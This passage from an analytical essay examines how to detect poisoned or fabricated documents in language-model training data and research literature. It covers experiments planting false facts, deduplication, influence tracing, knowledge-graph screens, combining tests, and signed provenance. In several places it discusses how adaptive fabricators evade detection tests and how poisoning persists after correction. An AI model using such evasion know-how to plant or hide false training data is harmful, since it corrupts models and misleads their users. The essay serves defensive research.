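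Removing the false statements from later training did not repair the damage. In one experiment, further training that never mentioned the affected countries raised the number of answers beginning with the false capital from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements corrected the direct answers but not always the decisions. In models where false statements had replaced the true ones, the program found the right capital in 10.8% of games after correction, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Clean models with the same extra training reached 88.4%. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, the figure after correction was 82.7%. This case is closer to real poisoning, since an adversary can seldom remove the accurate text.

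Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over a range of matters, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers about the fires from models trained on the posts, compared with 1 of 36 from models trained on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, and others gave 133, 18 or 13. A search for the number 183 would therefore have missed more than half of the false accounts.

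The posts made up 1.76% of the training text in this experiment, a far larger share than an adversary could expect in a complete training set. The models were also fairly small. The results are therefore better evidence of how to test a poisoned model than of how often poisoning would succeed.

### Removing near-duplicates

Developers already compare documents with one another on a huge scale, because training on repeated text wastes computing power. The usual method splits each document into overlapping sequences of words. The similarity J of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either.

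Comparing every pair would take far too long, so a technique called MinHash condenses each document into a short list of numbers. The probability that two documents agree on any one number equals J. Software arranges the numbers in b bands of r numbers each and picks out pairs that agree on a whole band, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ.

*Zyda* (2024), an open training set, used sequences of 13 words and, for its stricter threshold, 9 bands of 13 numbers. The formula gives these detection rates:

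| Similarity of two documents | Chance of detection |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 95% | 99.8% |

Zyda's developers report a false positive rate of 2.5% and a false negative rate of 3.3% for these settings. They calculated both rates from the formula, and the figures match a calculation that treats every degree of similarity as equally common, whereas most pairs of documents in a real training set have almost nothing in common. The rates also describe errors in finding duplicates, not errors in finding fabrications.

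Duplication is far too common to be a sign of fabrication. *FLUX* (2026) combined two already filtered web crawls and discarded about 34% of the data as near-duplicates. Most of this was presumably innocent repetition. Deleting duplicates does little harm because one copy normally remains. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) accepts some false positives so that the process runs quickly, and keeps whichever document ranks higher for source and quality.

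Removing duplicates can still weaken a campaign that reposts the same article, since hundreds of copies would be reduced to one. But a language model can cheaply write articles that make the same claim in different words, and these may share no 13-word sequence. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, removing duplicates had no effect on how many planted comments survived. A search for similar meanings, like CleanBase's, would be harder to evade, but with a false positive rate of 1.6%, it would wrongly flag about four million of 260 million documents.

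The computing requirements are manageable. *SEDD* (2025) removed duplicates from 1.2 trillion tokens in three hours on 32 graphics processors. *LSHBloom* (2024) estimates that an ordinary MinHash index for 100 billion documents would need 555 terabytes, and that its own method would need 32 terabytes.

### Source histories

Developers' filters for selecting good text are not designed to detect manipulation. Graf and colleagues found in tests that 5.5% of planted comments passed these filters, compared with 7.2% of genuine ones. They therefore suggest looking at where text came from. A developer could strip out comments, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare snapshots of a page and treat newly added comments as riskier.

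Nobody seems to have measured how well these ideas work. Stripping out comments would reliably remove text planted there, but it would also remove genuine discussions. Comparing snapshots would flag every honest new comment along with the planted ones. Neither would stop an adversary who publishes false articles on their own website, where the false text is the main content of the page. To detect those articles, the developer would need the kind of ownership records used to expose the Pravda network.

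Source histories are easiest to use when the developer knows exactly which file to expect. The integrity checks described by Carlini and colleagues rely on this knowledge, but they can't detect manufactured evidence that was already in the original file.

### Retraction lists

A developer could also remove every paper that a journal has retracted. Matching papers against a list is easy and should produce few false matches, but retraction lists omit many of the suspect papers that investigators have already found. Filtering with a list from late 2025 would have removed only 2.5% of the Pharmakon network's publications, and lists include only about a third of the papers that Richardson and colleagues connected through duplicated images. Journals may also retract a paper long after a model has trained on it, and nobody retracts the news stories and web pages that repeat its findings.

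A list may remove some sound results too, because journals sometimes retract papers for reasons such as inadequate ethical approval.

Models don't reliably learn about retractions from ordinary training. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models on the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models classified 82% to 88% of these papers as not retracted. Even when they correctly identified a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong. They falsely claimed a retraction in only 28 of nearly 49,000 answers about other papers.

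Thelwall also asked the models to report only "clear errors" in the methods of ordinary papers. They reported errors in 58% to almost 100% of the papers, depending on the model and the journal. In a spot check, some of these were not real errors and others were trivial, so a developer couldn't use the models' judgements in place of a list.

Other tests had similar results. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on a list of 132 publications, including 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt. The chatbots were unreliable at identifying the retracted papers and gave different results when asked again. An article reposted by the AI Incident Database describes a study in which researchers asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers cited retracted papers in five cases and advised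 caution in only three. These models are no longer current, and systems that search the web can check whether a paper has been retracted, but they may not do so.

Labelling retracted papers may work better than deleting them. Thelwall's comparison set accidentally included three papers with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When the models were given the full texts, they recognised the retraction in eight of nine cases. But the label was in the models' input when they answered, so this result doesn't show whether they would retain it from training.

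### Tracing an answer back to its source

A developer can start from a suspicious answer and look for the training text behind it, instead of screening everything. The answer gives the developer a specific question to investigate, which a general screen lacks, but someone has to notice a problem first. This method also requires access to the training data, which most companies keep private.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for exact wording. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the tool starts at each word of an answer, finds the longest sequence from there that also appears in the training text, and keeps only sequences that aren't part of a longer match. This works well if the model repeats its source word for word. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026)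 tested computer code and found that changing the names in a passage broke up the long matches, so the true source often no longer ranked first. Answers from the models in the bushfire study would be similarly hard to trace, because the models kept the story but changed the number.

Other methods estimate *influence*, meaning how much a passage contributed to an answer. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, did this for a model with 8 billion parameters and all 160 billion tokens of its training set. Their method, TrackStar, starts from the gradient of a passage, which describes how training on it would change the model's parameters. It compresses the gradient into a list of 65,536 numbers, adjusts it and scales it to length 1. If G is the resulting list, then

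influence = G(passage) · G(answer),

which is high if learning the passage and learning the answer would change the model in similar ways.

TrackStar found a passage stating the relevant fact among its top ten results for 51.5% of facts, while an ordinary keyword search did so for 84.5%. But one extra training step on a passage TrackStar found raised the probability of the answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for a passage from the keyword search. A model may therefore have learned a claim from passages other than those that state it.

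A wrong answer may also have no single source. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 wrong answers and found supporting passages for only 28.5% of them, and many of these supported answers were acceptable alternatives. The rest often looked like guesses from partial information, such as a nationality inferred from a person's name.

Two smaller tests used deliberately altered training data. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, changed names in factual statements, such as Microsoft to Google, and measured what share of the relevant examples each method placed in its top 50. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the best gradient method found 62.6%, comparing the model's internal representations of the texts found 62.5%, and keyword search found 31.3%. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports that a method that also uses internal representations found planted trigger examples with nearly perfect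 precision, while gradient methods did poorly. That training set had 5,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned. Finding 250 documents among hundreds of millions is far harder, and success on the small set doesn't show that the method can do it.

Storage is another obstacle. TrackStar's index took up 87 terabytes, and at the same rate a training set of 10 trillion tokens would need about 5,400 terabytes. A keyword search needs far fewer resources. For a factual claim, it could be a sensible first step, followed by influence estimates for only the passages it finds.

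### Accepted knowledge and new findings

Since benchmarks missed the poisoning, Alber and colleagues proposed checking a medical model's output against a *knowledge graph*, a database of relationships such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". The screen flags text that states a relationship that isn't in the graph. Because it checks the output and not the training text, it can catch an error whatever its cause. However, it doesn't identify the documents responsible or prevent the model from learning from them.

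The screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. Together these figures imply that about 80% of its flags were correct. The false positive rate implied by these figures depends on how much of the test content was harmful. If half was, the screen wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless content, and if a fifth was, about 6%. Harmful content should be rarer in ordinary use. If it made up 1% of a model's output, about 4% of flags would be correct at the higher false positive rate and about 14% at the lower one.

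The same check can fail as a screen for training text, because a graph contains only what its builders already accept. Suppose 1,000 papers each report a relationship that is missing from the graph, and ten of the papers are fabricated. The screen would flag all 1,000, so only 1% of the flags would be correct, which is no better than picking from those papers at random.

A knowledge-graph screen could remove important correct findings. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. A graph based on the textbooks of the time would have rejected Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's evidence that a bacterium usually caused ulcers. Such a screen could also remove sound studies that find an accepted treatment ineffective, even though the literature already lacks null results. But a fabricated study that supports the accepted view would pass, which would benefit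 a company defending an established product. No one seems to have published a measurement of how many correct new findings such a screen would remove.

Updating the graph from recent papers would reduce the delay, but it would also give adversaries a way to insert false findings. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether someone could use AI-written text to corrupt graphs built from the medical literature. Waiting for independent confirmation before adding a finding makes this harder, but it leaves the graph out of date on the subjects where a model most needs reliable new evidence.

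## Combining tests that fabricators know about

Most of the tests described so far are too weak to rely on alone, so an operator may want to combine several. How much this helps depends on whether the tests make mistakes on the same items and how many of them a fabricator can defeat with one change.

### Likelihood ratios

A test result is evidence of fabrication to the extent that fabricated items produce it more often than genuine ones. The *likelihood ratio* (LR) measures this. With sensitivity S and false positive rate F, it is S / F for a flag and (1 − S) / (1 − F) for a pass. A test with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate has a likelihood ratio of 90 for a flag and about 0.1 for a pass. To combine two tests, an analyst multiplies the odds that an item is fabricated by the ratio for each result:

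odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂.

Treating the test results as independent evidence is valid only if the tests are *conditionally independent*. Among genuine items, failing one test must not make failing the other more or less likely, and the same must hold among fabricated items.

In the earlier collection of 2.68 million genuine documents and 500 planted ones, the odds that a document is planted are 1 to 5,360 before any test. If each test has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, one flag raises the odds to about 1 to 60, and flags from two independent tests raise them to 8,100 to 5,360, or about 3 to 2. The table shows what happens under different rules when tests have these rates.

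| Rule for flagging a document | Planted, caught | Planted, missed | Genuine, wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fails one test, the only one used | 450 | 50 | 26,800 | 1.7% |
| Fails both, independent errors | 405 | 95 | 268 | 60% |
| Fails both, 20% overlap in false flags | 405 | 95 | 5,360 | 7.0% |
| Fails both, identical false flags | 405 | 95 | 26,800 | 1.5% |
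| Fails either, independent errors | 495 | 5 | 53,332 | 0.9% |

If both tests wrongly flag the same genuine documents, adding the second test removes no false flags and loses 45 planted documents, so the operator is slightly worse off than with one test. Partial overlap also greatly weakens the second test. If a genuine document that fails one test has a 20% chance of failing the other, instead of 1%, the likelihood ratio of the second flag falls from 90 to 0.90/0.20 = 4.5, and there are twenty times as many false flags as with independent tests.

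Overlaps like this are likely because one honest mistake can cause several failures. A paper that gives the wrong number of participants may fail both GRIM and GRIMMER. A paper that labels a standard error as a standard deviation can fail Carlisle's test and also appear to show a far larger effect than other studies. In groups of 100, this mistake makes the effect size ten times too big.

Dominy reports that paper mill investigators disregard a single warning sign but look more closely when they find several. This works if the signs have separate causes, but an independent researcher may have no earlier papers, no university address and no registered funder for the same innocent reason.

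An operator can measure the overlap by running both tests on the same sample of trusted documents. In a sample of 10,000, each test should flag about 100. About one should fail both if the tests' errors are independent, and about 20 if the overlap is 20%.

### Missed fabrications and the easiest test

Requiring two flags nearly doubles the number of planted documents the operator misses, from 50 to 95. The loss is greater with weaker tests. If three independent tests each catch half of the fabricated items, only one in eight fails all three.

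Requiring two flags also helps an adaptive fabricator, who has to pass only one of the tests and can choose the easier one. If the operator instead flags documents that fail either test, the fabricator has to pass both, but the number of false flags doubles.

Mo and colleagues propose screening clinical trials in layers. Software would check every trial first, reviewers would prioritise the flagged ones, and statisticians would examine those that still raised concerns. This saves labour, but a fabricator whose trial passes the automated checks may avoid the later ones. Sending some unflagged trials to the later stages would reduce this risk.

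Flagging documents that fail either test works poorly if one change defeats both. Suppose both tests depend on wording, and rewording the 500 planted documents lowers each test's sensitivity from 90% to 20%. The operator catches about 180 documents instead of 495. If only one test depended on wording and the other compared results with independent data, the operator would still catch about 460. Similarly, a fabricator who invents the records first and calculates the statistics from them passes GRIM, GRIMMER, SPRITE and statcheck together, so passing all four is hardly more reassuring than passing one.

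Two tests work best together when passing one makes the other harder to pass. For example, a fabricator can keep a funnel plot symmetrical by inventing large studies, but those are easier to expose by checking a registry.

### INSPECT-SR

People who write systematic reviews of clinical trials already combine many checks. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*, present a tool for deciding whether a trial is trustworthy enough to include. It has 21 checks in four groups:

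- **Notices after publication (3 checks):** retractions, expressions of concern, and problems with the team's other studies.
- **Conduct and transparency (5):** ethical approval, registration, differences between the registration and the paper, and whether the recruitment and methods were feasible.
- **Text and figures (2):** duplicated or incompatible text, and manipulated or duplicated images.
- **Results (11):** implausible group sizes, baseline data, dropout or effects, impossible means and variances, statistical errors, and contradictions within or between publications.

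The team began with 76 checks drawn from earlier research and a survey of experts, and tried them on trials from 50 Cochrane reviews. They then put a revised list of 69 to a Delphi survey, in which participants score each item, see the other participants' scores, and score it again. The second round had 134 participants. A check passed if at least 80% of them rated its usefulness at 7 or more out of 9, and 29 passed. Consensus meetings reduced these to 21. The selection therefore relied heavily on expert opinion, and no check has a measured likelihood ratio for fabrication.

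Forty people tested a draft on trials, and 37 thought their own judgements were reasonable, which isn't evidence that the judgements were correct. The median time was 45 minutes per trial. At that speed, one person would need about 500 hours to examine the 673 documents that fail both tests in the example with independent errors. If both tests falsely flagged the same documents, the work would take more than 20,000 hours.

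INSPECT-SR relies on the reviewer's judgement rather than a scoring formula. After each group of checks, the reviewer decides whether there are no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns, and the overall judgement should normally be at least as severe as the worst of these. This avoids counting one mistake several times, as adding up failed checks would. For example, a wrong number of participants could make a trial fail the checks for inconsistent numbers, impossible means and contradictions between tables and text. But without a formula, different reviewers may reach different conclusions from the same answers.

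Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two people independently assess every eligible trial, and that reviewers exclude trials that raise serious concerns. Not all reviews do this. For *A systematic review and meta-analysis evaluating the effect of exercise*, which concerns swelling after cancer treatment, one author applied the tool alone, and the results did not affect which trials were included.

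Wilkinson and colleagues give no figures for agreement between assessors. The best available evidence is about an older checklist, the Research Integrity Assessment (RIA). Weibel, Meybohm and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials*, applied it to 206 reports of COVID-19 treatment trials. A beginner and a more experienced reviewer separately classed each report as "no concern", "awaiting classification" or excluded. The table shows how often they disagreed and a weighted Cohen's κ, which counts larger disagreements more heavily.

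| Part of the checklist | Disagreements | Weighted κ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retraction | 5% | 0.75 |
| Registration | 37% | 0.53 |
| Ethical approval | 39% | 0.23 |
| Authorship | 8% | 0.52 |
| Plausibility of methods | 35% | 0.31 |
| Plausibility of results | 49% | 0.12 |
| Overall decision | 31% | 0.50 |

Agreement was lowest on whether the results were plausible, the question closest to the forensic tests. Two experts might agree more often, but INSPECT-SR also relies on judgements of plausibility and could have the same problem.

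After a senior reviewer settled the disagreements, 57 of the 206 reports were free of concerns. The team excluded 59 reports on the basis of only two of the checklist's six parts, 51 because the trial was not registered before it began and eight because they had been retracted. They excluded none for implausible methods or results.

Many of the remaining concerns may have been harmless. The team sent 165 queries to trial authors and received 35 replies, which cleared 28 trials. Using only trials without concerns reduced the median number per meta-analysis from seven to two. This often made the results less certain but rarely changed their direction.

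It is hard to measure how often INSPECT-SR is wrong about fabrication. Wilkinson and colleagues warn against using retractions as ground truth, because journals' decisions to retract are partly arbitrary. They also say that the tool is not a test for fraud, since a fatal but honest error can look like fraud.

### Secret and public tests

Authors never learn when the classifier from *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* flags their manuscripts. This secrecy is meant to stop paper mills from adjusting their templates in response. The developers also share the list of flagged papers only on reasonable request. As a safeguard, editors use several tools and never reject a manuscript because of this flag alone.

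CleanBase missed 20% of the documents from an adversary who knew only its method and 96% from one who knew everything, which gives some idea of how much secrecy may help. The two adversaries used different techniques, however, so secrecy may not explain the whole difference. Secrecy also becomes less effective as a test is used, because a mill that submits hundreds of manuscripts can see which kinds journals accept, even if no editor explains why.

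A secret test is much harder to challenge. An author whose mean fails GRIM can point out that one participant skipped a question, but an author flagged by the secret classifier doesn't know there is anything to explain. Other researchers also can't run the classifier on ordinary Chinese papers to measure its false positive rate, which is the most important missing figure. Mo and colleagues argue that screening systems should have explainable outputs and documented error rates, because a false flag can delay sound evidence and damage reputations.

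Kirkham's *INSPECT-SR Guidance* sets out the INSPECT-SR checks on an open website, where fabricators can read them too. Wilkinson and colleagues expect the tool to detect and deter many more fake trials than it helps to create, because many fabricators assume that nobody will look. They present no data on this, and they call for research on whether people or language models can get around the tool. Their expectation is more convincing for a careless author than for a company that has planned a campaign to influence a regulator.

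An operator could publish a test's method and error rates but keep its exact settings secret. Outsiders could then judge the approach, although they would have to trust the reported error rates unless someone independent had access to the full test.

#### Random audits

A journal could also select papers at random for a thorough examination. Suppose it requests the raw data for 5% of accepted trials and exposes 80% of the fabricated ones it examines. Each fabricated trial then has a 4% chance of exposure. A mill with 50 such trials has an 87% chance of having at least one exposed, while a company with five has an 18% chance.

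A fabricator can't avoid a random audit by improving a paper's wording or arithmetic, because papers are chosen regardless of their content. Random audits also include papers that passed other tests, so they can show how many fabrications those tests miss. They are much less useful if fabrications are rare. A random sample of 1,000 documents from the collection of 2.68 million would have only about a 17% chance of including any of the 500 planted documents.

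#### Delayed disclosure

Another option is to keep a classifier secret while journals rely on it, then release it two years later with the flagged papers and the results of any investigations. Researchers could then measure its errors, and authors could respond to the flags. Paper mills could study it too, but they couldn't reword papers that journals had already published, so it would still work on the older literature.

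By then, the journals would need a new test for new manuscripts. An author who had lost a promotion over a delayed paper would also gain little from an explanation two years later. Independent researchers with confidential access from the start would find some of the errors sooner. Delayed disclosure is less suitable for web pages because their owners can edit them at any time.

### What each signal costs to forge

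The table ranks signals of genuineness roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive to forge.

| Signal | What forging it takes | What still limits the fabricator |
|---|---|---|
| Natural wording | A rewrite by a language model | Very little |
| Consistent arithmetic | Invented records and ordinary statistics software | An editor may ask for the records |
| References that exist | A database search | The cited papers may not support the claim |
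| Realistic raw data | Expertise, or genuine data to imitate | Relationships that the fabricator doesn't know about |
| A long publication history | Years of work, or help from established researchers | Anyone involved may talk |
| Agreement with independent data | A result close to the genuine ones, or control of the other sources | A result close to the genuine ones changes the answer less |

The order of the signals in the table depends on the fabricator, since a rich company may find it easier to recruit a respected academic than to imitate a complicated dataset. Agreement with independent data is the only signal in the table that both makes fabrication harder and limits what a fabricator gains, but it works only where such data exist.

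Simple tests still catch careless fabricators, so operators can keep using them, but they should give little weight to a pass. If fabricators have learned to reword their documents, and a wording test now catches only 5% of those documents while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.99 = 0.96, which barely changes the odds that a document is fabricated.

If fabricators adapt to a test, a flag can even become evidence that an article is genuine. About half of psychology articles contain an inconsistent p-value. If software calculated the statistics in most fabricated articles, and only 10% of fabricated articles contained an inconsistency, a flag would be one-fifth as likely in a fabricated article as in a genuine one, a likelihood ratio of 0.2.

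### Records made before the result

A fabricator can revise a finished paper until it passes a test, but can't easily change a dated record that somebody else holds. Such records are most useful if they were made before anyone knew the result.

#### Trial registration

Researchers register a trial by describing its plan in a public database, ideally before the first participant joins. Readers can then check whether the main outcome or the number of participants in the published paper differs from the plan. Registration shows that somebody declared the plan by a certain date, but not that the trial took place.

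A fraudster can register a fictional trial, wait a plausible time and then publish results that match the plan exactly. Honest researchers often depart from their plans. Mo and colleagues cite an audit of 67 trials in five leading medical journals, which found that an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial had been added without disclosure. Software that checked only for differences from the registration could therefore flag many real trials and pass an invented one. Registration still slows the fraudster down, and any hospital named in the record can deny having taken part.

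Missing registration is weak evidence of fraud. Weibel and colleagues stress that it makes a trial harder to verify but doesn't show that the results are false. About a quarter of the trials in their study lacked advance registration. Even if every fabricated trial lacked it, the likelihood ratio would be only about 4. If 1.9% of trials were fabricated, about 7% of those flagged for missing advance registration would be fabricated.

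#### Shared raw data

Authors who share raw data show that they have a dataset and let others check whether it produces the published results. *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, a meta-analysis of a fertility treatment, obtained raw data for eight trials. Seven raised no major concerns, and the reviewers excluded the eighth because of a history of retractions. All 14 trials with a full paper but no raw data failed a trustworthiness checklist.

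This contrast doesn't show that the missing data were false, because the reviewers used different tools for the two groups and many of the failures concerned registration. Researchers with sound data may also be more willing to share them.

A fraudster can satisfy a request for data by inventing a dataset, and some datasets made with GPT-4o have passed forensic examination. Trial data would be more convincing if researchers deposited it regularly during the trial instead of in one file at the end. If a repository received each week's records as patients joined, nobody could later alter the early records without leaving a trace. A fraudster would have to invent the patients gradually, before knowing which checks an examiner might use years later.

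#### Signed provenance

A digital signature can show whether anyone has altered a file. Software first calculates a *hash*, a short string that changes if even one character of the file does. The signer then uses a private key to create the signature from the hash:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file).

Anyone with the matching public key can check a file's digital signature. If a trusted third party also signs the file's hash and the date, the file must have existed by then. A laboratory instrument could sign each measurement, the hospital running the study could sign the complete dataset, and a repository could record every later version.

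Tests on the data often miss edited copies of real datasets, but signatures would work well against them. Gyevnár and colleagues altered real datasets. If the owners had signed the original files, an AI agent could have seen that the altered copies lacked the owners' valid signatures.

The adversary could still sign an altered copy with a different key and produce a valid signature, so the agent has to know whose key to trust. Dominy quotes the developer of an identity service for researchers, who says that selling authorship is low-risk partly because identities are easy to fabricate. Verified identities would link a key to a real person, but a dishonest researcher with a verified identity could still sign invented data, or put the wrong sample into an instrument that signs whatever it measures.

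Most existing evidence has no signature from a trusted institution, so rejecting unsigned files would remove nearly all of it. A likelihood ratio can take signatures into account without rejecting every file that lacks one. If 2% of genuine datasets and 0.1% of fabricated ones are signed, for example, a signature cuts the odds of fabrication by a factor of 20, while its absence raises them by only about 2%.
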